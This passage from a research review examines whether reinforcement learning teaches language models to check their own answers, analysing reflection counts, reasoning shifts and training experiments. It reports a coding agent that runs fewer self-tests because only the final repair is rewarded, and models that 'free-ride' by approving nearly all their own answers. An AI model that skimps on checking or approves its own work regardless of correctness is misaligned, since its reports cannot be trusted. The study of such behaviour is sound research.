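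To examine the sudden lengthening that others had taken for an aha moment, the pilot study's researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. The reward r had three levels:

- r = 0 if the program could not read the answer because of its format
- r = 0.1 if the format was right but the answer was wrong
- r = 1 if both were right

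Response length first fell and then rose sharply. Before step 88, the model mainly learned to get the 0.1 reward for finishing within the length limit and putting its answer in the right place, which eliminated many long, rambling failures. After that, it could increase its reward further only by getting more answers right, so it made more attempts at each puzzle and its responses grew longer. The apparent moment of insight was this shift from learning one part of the reward to learning another.

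In a second run, on mathematics, the number of reflective phrases did not rise and fall with response length. That run was still in progress when the researchers published, so the published results cover only early training.

GRPO divides by response length, which gives long wrong responses a lighter penalty per token. To test the effect, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the original formula and with a corrected one that drops both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Responses lengthened in both runs while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing only under the original formula. The corrected formula also produced much shorter wrong answers on test problems. A Llama model showed the same contrast.

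It is unclear how much dividing by response length affected R1-Zero. The formula in the *Nature* supplement is written for whole responses and does not divide by length. Dividing by length also gives short right responses more credit per token, which should favour shorter right responses, but R1-Zero's right and wrong responses lengthened by almost the same factor.

A much larger experiment found the opposite effect. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters. In tests on the smaller model, responses grew longer without the division by length and stayed flat with it. The division favours both short right responses and long wrong ones, so its net effect may depend on how often the model is right and on other details of the training. A graph of response length is therefore hard to interpret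 without the exact formula.

Tang and colleagues also found cases where responses grew longer with little benefit. This happened even on easy problems that the model already solved at the first attempt. Doubling the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens made responses nearly twice as long but barely raised the reward. When the answer format was loosely specified, the model added endless garbled text after its answer. A raw count of reflective words could rise in all these cases even if the model's checking did not improve.

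### Ten base models under similar training

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, trained ten base models with GRPO and tracked the models' behaviour as well as the length of their responses. The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each trained on about 8,000 school and competition mathematics problems suited to its ability, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers left out GRPO's division by response length.

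At intervals during training, the researchers used the language model GPT-4o to search the models' answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, for four behaviours. These were verification (checking an intermediate result), backtracking (abandoning an approach after finding an error), setting subgoals, and enumeration (working through all the cases). Only verification and backtracking are self-checking. The accuracy figures below are averages over six mathematics tests.

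| Base model | Accuracy before and after | Judged behaviour during training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | Verification and backtracking rise from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% → 22.0% | Verification and enumeration rise three- to fourfold |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | Verification and enumeration rise three- to fourfold |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | Subgoals rise four- to fivefold, verification noticeably |
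| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.5% → 36.1% | Subgoals rise four- to fivefold, verification noticeably |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | Already frequent, little change |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | Already frequent, little change |
| Mistral-7B | 5.3% → 18.6% | Rare throughout |

Similar training thus produced a steep rise in checking in one model and almost none in another. The larger Qwen models gained 15 or 16 percentage points of accuracy without checking much more often, so reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers in other ways. The many early reproductions of R1-Zero that started from Qwen2.5 are limited evidence of how training affects checking, because the behaviour was largely in place before the researchers began to measure it.

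Mistral-Small-24B comes closest to a model that learned to check from nothing. After training, it substituted a solution back into the original expression and, when the solution failed, wrote "let's try another possibility". Zeng and colleagues describe the change as the emergence of reflection from scratch. But reinforcement learning can build on a behavior that starts at a rate of almost zero. The researchers sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems per batch. If only one response in a thousand contained a check, each batch would include about eight examples.

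The judged rates give the share of responses that contain a behaviour at least once, so they can rise simply because responses get longer. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from about 300 tokens to more than 1,200. If any stretch of 300 tokens had a 5% chance of including a check, a 1,200-token response would include one 18.5% of the time, so length alone could account for a three- to fourfold increase. Length is a less likely explanation for Mistral-Small-24B's rise from 1% to 50%, because responses would have to become about 70 times as long to produce it.

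The judge's instructions may also have raised the figures, because they included a direction for GPT-4o to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors". This would inflate the rates throughout training, and it could make the trend steeper if later responses contained more text that looked like checking.

Even so, the judge detected behaviours that keyword counts missed. For DeepSeek-Math-7B, the researchers also counted seven terms, including "wait", "recheck" and "however". These terms stayed rare and their frequency barely changed, while the behaviours the judge identified became more common. When the researchers read the responses themselves, they found checks that used none of the listed words. In one, the model recalculated a dot product before using it to find an angle. As with R1-Zero, whether a run appears to show change depends on the measure used.

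Response length was no better a guide. It increased in nine of the ten models, including Mistral-7B, whose longer responses contained incoherent text that mixed languages.

Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning also changed how often models reflected. Zeng and colleagues gave Mistral-Small-24B 100 or 500 steps of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on short worked solutions before reinforcement learning. After 100 steps, verification and backtracking peaked at lower levels than in the run from the base model. After 500, verification declined in the later part of reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that imitating short solutions limits what the model later explores. A developer who adds an SFT stage could therefore see less checking emerge from the same reinforcement learning.

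### Larger runs and other training methods

Tang and colleagues illustrate self-verification in the trillion-parameter *Ring-Zero* model with an example, but do not count how often it occurs over training. Such a count might have settled whether checking emerges more readily at scale. In the example, the model calculates how much liquid a partly filled cylindrical tank contains. It compares its result with a standard formula, writes "Wait", goes back over an integral and finds that everything agrees. The check is real, but it leaves the answer unchanged, so it cannot show whether the model would have caught an error.

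The researchers also report that the 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward to develop self-verification and structured formatting, whereas the larger model developed both without one. They take this as evidence that scale replaces hand-designed methods. Without counts, it is unclear whether the smaller model never checked its work or did so less often than they wanted.

After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the researchers selected the shortest correct solutions, had the model cut passages it classified as redundant, including repeated verification, and retrained the base model on the shortened solutions. Accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 84.2% to 88.1%. The retraining changed more than the amount of checking, but the result suggests that many of the repeated checks were unnecessary.

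Other training methods can increase or reduce reflection. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) counts reflective words in the responses of different versions of Qwen3-4B to three sets of competition problems. The starting model averaged 3.6 per response. A method that learns from reference solutions reduced this to 2.2, and one that learns from the model's own unverified attempts reduced it to 0.8. The paper's method, which penalises flawed reasoning, raised it to 7.5.

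The change in that last average was uneven across benchmarks. The count barely moved on AIME 2024, from 6.8 to 6.9, but rose from 2.2 to 7.5 on AIME 2025. Because these are counts per response at the end of training, they don't show how the count changed during training or how much of the change came from response length.

### When agents check less

Researchers can measure checking more concretely in a coding agent, a model that edits and runs software, because they can count the tests it runs without interpreting any words. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B to repair software. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the final repair passed the task's tests and 0 otherwise. The agent could also run its own tests before submitting.

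The agent went through 1,058 training tasks twice. It ran an average of 2.87 tests per attempt in the first ten updates of the first pass, or epoch, and 1.58 in the first ten updates of the second, a fall of 45%. Its average success rate on three repair benchmarks still rose from 31.1% to 35.3% over the whole of training.

Test runs also declined in two other configurations. They fell from 3.16 to 1.78 per attempt when the agent received written advice on repair strategies during training, and from 2.83 to 1.21 when it also had extra tools, including one for running tests, and reminders to check its work. The researchers trained each configuration only once and present the figures as descriptive, without establishing a cause.

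One harmless explanation is that the second epoch repeats the tasks of the first, so the agent may find the right repair sooner and have less need to test it. But the reward depends only on the final repair, so an agent that skips a test and happens to be right also earns full credit. Fewer tests could therefore mean greater skill, less care or both.

A further change to the agent's tools gives some reason to think that the agent had stopped running some tests that would still have helped it. The researchers made the tool that prepares a repair for submission run related tests automatically and report any failures to the agent. In a comparison with 184 attempts on each side, the success rate was 6.3% higher in relative terms with the update. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the update changed more than the testing.

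## Whether a reflection improves the answer

Reinforcement learning can make a model reflect more often without making its reflections more useful. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), the largest study of their usefulness over the course of training, analysed more than a million reasoning traces from models at different stages. Changes of approach were rare, usually accompanied wrong answers, and did not become more useful as training went on.

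### A million traces

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, separately on three kinds of task: cryptic crossword clues, mathematics, and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded grid. They tested the model every 50 steps, from step 0 to 950, on the same 130 clues, 500 MATH-500 problems and 500 Rush Hour boards. At each checkpoint the model attempted every item eight times at each of four temperatures, producing 723,200 traces in total. They also collected 320,000 traces from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained for 500 steps on mathematics only.

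GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a reasoning shift. A trace counted only if it had both a cue, such as "wait" or "scratch that", and a real change, such as a new method or the rejection of an earlier result. Many cues appear without a real change. On the picture puzzles of *AhaPro* (2026), only 21.1% of apparent aha moments in English traces, and 47.5% in Chinese ones, involved a substantive rethinking of the problem.

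Reasoning shifts are only one kind of self-checking. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro instructed their human annotators to exclude minor arithmetic fixes, so correcting 17 × 6 from 92 to 102 would probably not count as a shift. The shifts were also not wholly spontaneous, because the mathematics prompt told the model to repeat its steps if it spotted an error, and the crossword prompt gave it wording to use when reconsidering.

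By this standard, 6.31% of all traces contained a shift. An "aha moment" had to meet a stricter definition, which applies to one problem at one checkpoint:

1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below a threshold δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces with a shift was below a threshold δ₂.
3. At this checkpoint, traces with a shift are right more often than traces overall, by more than δ₃.

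The first two conditions require the event to be new, and the third requires it to be useful. The researchers' detector flagged 1.79% of samples, and even that is probably too many. In mathematics at temperature 0.7, only 2.4% of the flagged traces were right. With eight attempts per problem, the third condition requires at least one right answer among at most eight shifted traces, so accuracy should be at least 12.5%. Some flagged traces therefore cannot have met the full definition.

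The paper's examples are also weak evidence. In each of the five mathematics examples, the model shifted in one of its eight attempts, and only that attempt was marked correct. A lucky guess would produce the same result. In one of the five, the answer shown is −1/8, although the correct answer is 1/8.

### What the pooled average hides

Across all the traces from the 1.5B model, accuracy was 2.57% with a shift and 16.44% without one. The results look very different when the three tasks are separated.

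| Task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | about 1,000 (1.2%) | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | about 8,500 (2.6%) | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | about 45,800 (14.3%) | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| All three | about 55,300 (7.6%) | 2.57% | 16.44% |

Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solves with or without a shift, account for 83% of the traces with a shift but only 41% of those without. Even if shifted traces were exactly as accurate as the others on each of the three tasks, their pooled accuracy would be only about 5.2%, because so many of them come from Rush Hour. The mix of tasks therefore accounts for about 11 of the 14 percentage points between the pooled accuracies of traces with and without a shift.

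In crosswords, shifted traces were right twice as often as the others, but part of this may be copying. The prompt for every clue includes a worked example, "Shoe liner at home on fish", which takes a wrong path, reconsiders and arrives at INSOLE, and the same clue is in the test set. One of the paper's crossword aha moments is the model's response to this clue, which repeats the worked example almost word for word. The clue accounts for 640 traces, while only about 200 shifted crossword traces were right in total. When the researchers compared traces on the same clue, the advantage shrank to about 3 points and was not statistically significant.

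### Do shifts cause the wrong answers?

Mathematics is the fairest comparison, because the model can solve many of the problems and shifted in thousands of traces. The gap in mathematics is 18 points. The larger models also show gaps, with 28.2% against 66.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.2% against 45.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Hard problems could again cause both the shift and the wrong answer, so d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a regression that compares traces on the same problem. At temperature 0.7, the gap for the 1.5B model fell from 11.8 points to 6.2, so problem difficulty explains about half of it. At the three lower temperatures, the same-problem gap was about one point or less. The estimate for all four temperatures together is 8.3 points, which is larger than the estimate at any single temperature, though one would expect it to lie between them. The direction of the effect is consistent,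 but its size is uncertain.

Even two attempts at the same problem can differ before the model shifts its approach. In one, the model might make an error that leads to a contradiction, which gives it a reason to shift and also makes failure more likely. Suppose attempts with such an error succeed 5% of the time if the model carries on and 15% if it shifts, while attempts without one succeed 33% of the time. Shifting after an error would then triple the chance of success, but attempts with a shift would still succeed much less often than the rest.

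A better test, which the researchers did not run, would copy a trace up to the point of the shift, then continue it once with the shift and once without. Their description of shifts as "symptoms of unstable inference behavior" fits the data, but their comparison does not support the claim that shifts are "generally harmful to accuracy".

Some written checks may have no effect on the answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) measures how much each reasoning step affects the answer. On MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B had almost no effect. In one example, the model wrote a correct check but still gave the wrong answer. The share was nearly 30% for the larger Nemotron3-Super-120B.

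Shifts also did not become more useful during training. At temperature 0.7, traces with a shift were about as accurate as the others or less accurate at every stage. But this training changed the 1.5B model little, raising its accuracy in mathematics only from 31% to 35%. These runs also lasted at most 1,000 steps, while R1-Zero's use of "wait" spiked after step 8,000. A benefit that requires longer training or a larger model would not show up in these runs.

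The mathematics prompt also limited responses to 750 tokens, so a model that changed its approach halfway might not have had room to finish. In *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), Qwen3-8B used an average of 5,755 tokens on the same 500 problems and solved 97.4% of them. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's set-up, DeepSeek-R1 solved only a little over half, so the conditions seem to have suppressed much of its ability. They also report conflicting figures for how often it changed its approach, with at most 0.25% of traces in the main text and about 5% in the appendix.

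### Asking the model to reconsider

In a second experiment, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro queried the model again on every problem instead of waiting for it to shift on its own. They added the prompt "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the 1.5B model's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers but also made 23,500 right answers wrong.

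Dividing those counts by the number of wrong and right first answers shows how well the second pass discriminated:

| Model and task | First pass | Second pass | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 10.2% | 7% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
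| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

In mathematics, the 1.5B model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as to correct a wrong one. Its accuracy rose because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with more than about half its answers right would lose accuracy. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions of medium difficulty, where reflection helped when most of a model's sampled answers were wrong and often did harm when half or more were right. Starting accuracy isn't the only factor, though, since Llama started lower than Qwen2.5-7B and still lost accuracy.

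The 8.41-point gain is larger than a second attempt alone would be expected to produce. If the model answered afresh and the researchers graded only the new answer, the expected gain would be zero. Both answers would come from the same distribution, so on average the new attempt would lose as many correct answers as it gained.

But the reconsideration itself may not cause the improvement. The researchers did not test a neutral request such as "Answer the question again". A second pass also gives the model more tokens, which might let it finish answers that the 750-token limit had cut off, if it can build on its first attempt.

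The gain from reflection was larger when the model had been less certain, measured by how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens. The gain was 15.4 points for the least certain fifth of mathematics answers and 5.8 points for the rest. The uncertain answers were also wrong more often, so there were more errors to correct. A regression that controlled for the problem and the first answer showed no clear effect of uncertainty across 464,000 pairs, but a much smaller follow-up with three differently worded cues did.

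### Spending the same effort on fresh attempts

A developer who can run several passes could instead use them to sample fresh answers and choose the most common one. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this with several reflection methods at equal token counts. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. No method reliably beat repeated sampling. With the 7B model, methods that made the model criticise and rewrite its answer scored 3.6 to 10.1 points lower than repeated sampling.

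One of Mirzaei's methods, Reflexion, lets the model retry only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The 1.5B model judged its answer correct on every question, so it never retried.

Plain retries have a further advantage on code, because tests can identify a program that works. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) allowed models up to eight retries on 378 programming tasks. The 1.5B model passed 56.6% at the first attempt. Retries raised this to 74.9% when the model saw only the original task again, and to 68.8% when it saw its failed program and the test results.

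Verma attributes the difference to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program produced a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. The disadvantage of seeing the failed program shrank with model size, and by 7B the two methods were statistically tied. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) found that repair with error messages matched or beat fresh sampling in all but the weakest of the four models tested, Llama 3.1 8B.

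Training can also make self-correction useful in small models. *PAG* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to correct itself and tested it on MATH500. A vote among eight solutions, each given one round of correction, beat a vote among 32 fresh solutions.

*REIN* (2026), which trains models both to reflect and to decline to answer when unsure, reports the discrimination between right and wrong drafts that functional verification requires. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made only 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). Because most drafts were right to begin with, the net gain in accuracy was less than two percentage points.

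### Reflections after a first answer

Kang and colleagues studied what stronger models do after reaching an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked each line that gave a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of its marks in a sample. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

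More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged. In most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where it could have helped more.

These figures make the checking look weaker than it is, because even a perfect checker would confirm most answers if most of them were right. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Continuing past the first answer therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, though it used considerably more tokens.

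Their definition also excludes any checking before the first answer, which may be the most useful kind. *FoE* (2026) examined how reasoning models respond to their own errors and classed 67.1% of the responses within the first solution as true corrections. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct were more common than true corrections.

Kang and colleagues then tested what models learn from reflective text. They built six fine-tuning sets of 28 million tokens each by cutting correct responses off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. Models trained on responses with six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on responses with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later reflection for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that longer responses expose a model to more ways of solving a problem.

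Training on examples of successful correction did not teach the models to correct their errors either. The researchers varied the share of training responses that included a corrected error from 0% to 100%, but at every share, the models' next candidate answer after a wrong one was right only about 4% to 6% of the time.

In two models that already wrote long reasoning, reinforcement learning improved first answers by 7.7 points (7B model) and 4.6 points (32B model), while the benefit from reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. This suggests that rewarding right answers mostly teaches a model to get them right the first time. It is weaker evidence about models that don't already reflect when reinforcement learning starts.

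*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026) found the reverse on questions about videos. Reflection lowered accuracy before reinforcement learning and raised it afterwards, while first answers stayed about as accurate as before. The model gives an initial answer, reflects and then gives a final answer, and the reward depends on the final answer. If reflection repairs 30% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers, for example, improving first answers by 10 percentage points raises final accuracy by only 6. As reflection repairs more errors, improving the first answer adds less to the reward.

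### Right answers overturned

Kang and colleagues found a small net benefit, but reflection can also do more harm than good. Qwen Pilot (2026), a research team at Alibaba, applied reinforcement learning to the base model Qwen2.5-32B. The team describes an "Oops Moment", in which the model reaches a correct answer or a sound line of reasoning, then reflects needlessly and ends up wrong. In one example, the model had solved the problem but then wrote "Wait, let me double check", invented a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs and changed its answer to 15. Liu and colleagues had found such superficial self-reflection in base models, so reinforcement learning had not removed it.

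In the Qwen experiment, helpful "aha moments" occurred in about 1% of responses and harmful "oops moments" in nearly 3%, according to *FIPO*, Yang's (2026) slides for a talk at Peking University. The rates depend on what counts as sound reasoning, which was determined by how language models classified the responses.

The two results need not conflict. Kang and colleagues studied finished reasoning models and counted only changes between candidate answers. The Qwen team's definition also covers cases where the model abandons a correct path before it has an answer. The three-to-one ratio doesn't by itself mean the model was worse at judging right answers than wrong ones. If it was on the right track in three-quarters of its responses, it would overturn three times as many right answers as it repaired wrong ones, even at equal rates.

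### Changing an answer without writing it down

The most favourable evidence on unprompted changes of answer comes from a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly before it answers. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give.

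Cui and Ye ran the model for 30 passes on each of 260 four-option questions, with the options in 25 orders. They counted a backtrack if one option led for at least three passes and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm".

The model backtracked in 32% of instances, and these had 34% higher accuracy than the others. Cui and Ye do not say whether the 34% is relative or in percentage points, but their other results suggest it is relative. The model moved to the right answer in 52% of backtracks. A 34-point gap would put accuracy in the other instances at 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options. A relative difference would put it at about 39%.

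In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. The researchers take this as evidence that the model first picks an answer by surface similarity and then corrects itself. But their breakdown of abandoned options includes only wrong ones, which add up to 100%. Either the model never abandoned a right answer, which seems unlikely, or the researchers left those cases out. Without those cases, we can't compare how often backtracking repaired a wrong answer with how often it spoiled a right one, as we can in the second-pass experiment.

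The comparison also has the same weakness as the one for written shifts, because the questions on which the model backtracks may differ from the rest. An early lead for one option may be an unfinished calculation rather than an answer the model settled on and later reconsidered. It would be more informative to compare the accuracy of the leading option before and after each switch, including switches away from right answers.

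If models that write out their reasoning can also change their answers internally, counts of written shifts will miss some corrections. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that their detector would miss such changes.

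## Experiments that vary the base model, the examples and the reward

Counts of reflections can show when checking becomes common, but to find the cause, researchers have to change one part of training, such as the starting model, the example text or the reward, and keep the rest the same. In these experiments, rewarding right answers strengthened checking in models that already did some of it, but it rarely made a model a good judge of its own answers unless the reward also covered the judging.

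### The same training for two base models

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) trained two base models of similar size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the number game Countdown. They trained each for 250 steps, using proximal policy optimisation and four attempts per puzzle. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, while Llama reached only about 30%.

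The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label four behaviours in the responses: verification, backtracking, setting subgoals, and backward chaining (working back from the target). Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B showed more of them than the small Llama but seldom backtracked, so size alone did not make backtracking common. Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

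Qwen's checking became harder to see as training went on. At first it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried one combination after another until one worked. A count of reflective words would have fallen, even though the model was still comparing its results with the target.

### Priming with examples of checking

Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides how often they check. To isolate the effect of the behaviours, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on small sets of Countdown examples before reinforcement learning, a step they call priming. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the examples. One set demonstrated backtracking alone, three paired backtracking with each of the other three behaviours, and one demonstrated all four together. Two more sets served as controls, one with an empty chain of thought and the other with placeholder tokens matching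 the length of the real examples.

After priming with backtracking, Llama improved substantially during reinforcement learning and matched or exceeded Qwen. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% after either control, so longer responses alone did not help. Priming with empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the behaviours it had started with.

This is good evidence that the examples caused the improvement, because the primed and unprimed Llama were otherwise the same model. It doesn't show which behaviour was essential, since all five sets included backtracking. It also doesn't show that a Llama model needs priming to learn to check, because Zeng and colleagues saw verification become three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B under plain reinforcement learning.

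When a model had been primed with examples of all four behaviours, reinforcement learning made verification and backtracking more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. But subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when the examples paired it only with backtracking. Whether a behaviour persists therefore depends partly on which others the model has learned.

The most surprising result was that Llama primed only on examples with wrong answers did as well as Llama primed on the original set. A failed solution can still contain sound checks. Suppose the puzzle is to make 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. A solver might calculate 25 + 30 − 3 × 4 = 43 and correctly reject it as too high, calculate 30 − 25 + 3 × 4 = 17 and correctly reject it as too low, and then give up.

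Correctness still mattered in this experiment. The examples taught the model to test its attempts and try again, but the later reinforcement learning rewarded only right answers. Checking is also unusually easy in Countdown because the question gives the target, so the model can test a result without knowing the solution.

Gandhi and colleagues then tried to teach the habit through pretraining text instead of Countdown examples. Verification and backtracking were infrequent in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematical web datasets. The researchers used Qwen2.5-32B to select documents from one of the datasets, OpenWebMath, that contained the four behaviours and others that contained almost none of them. The same model rewrote both groups in a common format, producing two sets of 8.3 million tokens each.

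Llama was pretrained further on one set or the other and then given the same reinforcement learning. It performed about as well as Qwen after training on the behaviour-rich text, but improved little after training on the other text. Since Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both sets, its writing style alone cannot explain the difference. The result makes it more plausible that the thinking traces in Olmo 3's midtraining data changed what later reinforcement learning could build on.

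### Amplifying a skill or creating one

Researchers usually can't know exactly which skills a base model has already practised, because its pretraining text is too large. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic word problems. They set the difficulty by the number of operations and counted a solution as right only if every step and the final answer were right. The experiments directly test whether reinforcement learning can add a skill that pretraining did not provide, though they concern reasoning in general and do not measure self-checking.

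Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts does.

On problems within the pretraining range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The models became more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also raised pass@128 on longer problems, by up to 42%. Zhang and colleagues call the 11-to-14 range the model's "edge of competence" because the base model occasionally solved such problems. They conclude that reinforcement learning extends a model's ability when the training problems are hard but not out of reach.

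Training can raise pass@128 even when the base model already had the skill. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, its pass@128 is about 1%. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, pass@128 rises to about 72%. There is stronger evidence that the model gained something new, because training on problems with 11 to 14 operations also helped with problems of 15 to 20. The base model almost never solved those longer problems, and neither stage of training had included them. Even there, the model was combining operations it had learned in pretraining into longer chains.

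A second experiment tested how much pretraining exposure the model needed to transfer its skill to a different kind of story. The researchers generated problems with the same underlying arithmetic but different stories, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. During pretraining, one kind of story appeared at every length up to 20 operations, while the other appeared only in two-operation problems. The researchers varied the amount of the second kind. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model failed to transfer its skill to it. At 1%, the model succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

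The 1% figure applies to a toy model and may not hold for checking in a large one. But as in the priming results, a small amount of suitable text can be enough for reinforcement learning to work.

Zhang and colleagues also compared midtraining with reinforcement learning at equal computing cost. They estimated the cost of reinforcement learning in training tokens as:

T = 5/3 × N × r × L

Here N is the number of problems, r is the number of attempts at each problem (6), and L is the maximum length of an attempt (2,048 tokens). Reinforcement learning on one problem therefore takes about as much compute as midtraining on 20,480 tokens. Mostly midtraining with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems of 11 to 14 operations. A larger share of reinforcement learning worked better on problems of 15 to 20 operations, where combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning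 alone by 10.8%.

Meituan's LongCat team (2026) followed similar reasoning in *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report*. The team added synthetic examples of multi-step tool use to the midtraining of a 560-billion-parameter model because, it said, large-scale reinforcement learning is often inefficient and unstable if the model has not already been exposed to the basic behaviours. The new midtraining recipe raised pass@k on a test of tool use, but the team did not measure self-checking in that comparison.

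### Rewarding the verdict as well as the answer

In ordinary RLVR, checking earns a reward only through the answer. Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, rewarded it directly. Their models write a solution, an answer and then a verdict on whether the answer is correct, all in one response. A program compares both the answer and the verdict with the reference answer and assigns one of four rewards, provided the format is right:

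| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 1 | 0.5 |
| Answer wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the harder problems in the MATH dataset. Early in training, the models called nearly all their answers correct. Their verdicts became more accurate as their answers improved, because a model that approves everything gives the right verdict whenever its answer is right. The researchers call this *free-riding*. Once the answers were improving more slowly, the models learned to recognise some of their errors, and the verdicts began to improve faster than the answers. The researchers call this second phase *forced learning*.

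The reward values help to explain the first phase. Suppose a model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and a share p of its answers are right. Approving everything gives an average reward of p, and rejecting everything gives 0.5p + 0.25(1 − p), so approving everything is better when p exceeds one third. To get a higher reward than either policy gives, the model has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

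It is less certain that slower progress on answers caused the second phase. Discrimination would have earned extra reward from the start, and it may have appeared later only because it takes longer to learn. An experiment could test this by starting with a model whose answers had already stopped improving and checking whether it learned to discriminate at once. The two smaller models may also have begun to learn the approval habit earlier, because the researchers first fine-tuned them on correct responses from the 7B model's training run, which may have taught them to write "Correct". But the 7B model went through the same early phase without this fine-tuning.

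For comparison, the paper includes models rewarded only for their answers during training. The last column here gives the score a model with the same answers would get by rejecting all of them. All figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Model and reward | Answers right | Verdicts right | Verdicts right if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, answers only | 24.0% | 26.8% | 76.0% |
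| 1.5B, answers and verdicts | 26.6% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 3B, answers only | 32.5% | 35.8% | 67.5% |
| 3B, answers and verdicts | 33.9% | 77.0% | 66.1% |
| 7B, answers only | 41.7% | 46.6% | 58.3% |
| 7B, answers and verdicts | 44.1% | 73.7% | 55.9% |

When the models were rewarded only for their answers, their verdicts on those answers were right only slightly more often than the answers themselves. This is about what one would expect from models that approve almost everything. Learning to solve problems had not taught these models to recognise their failures.

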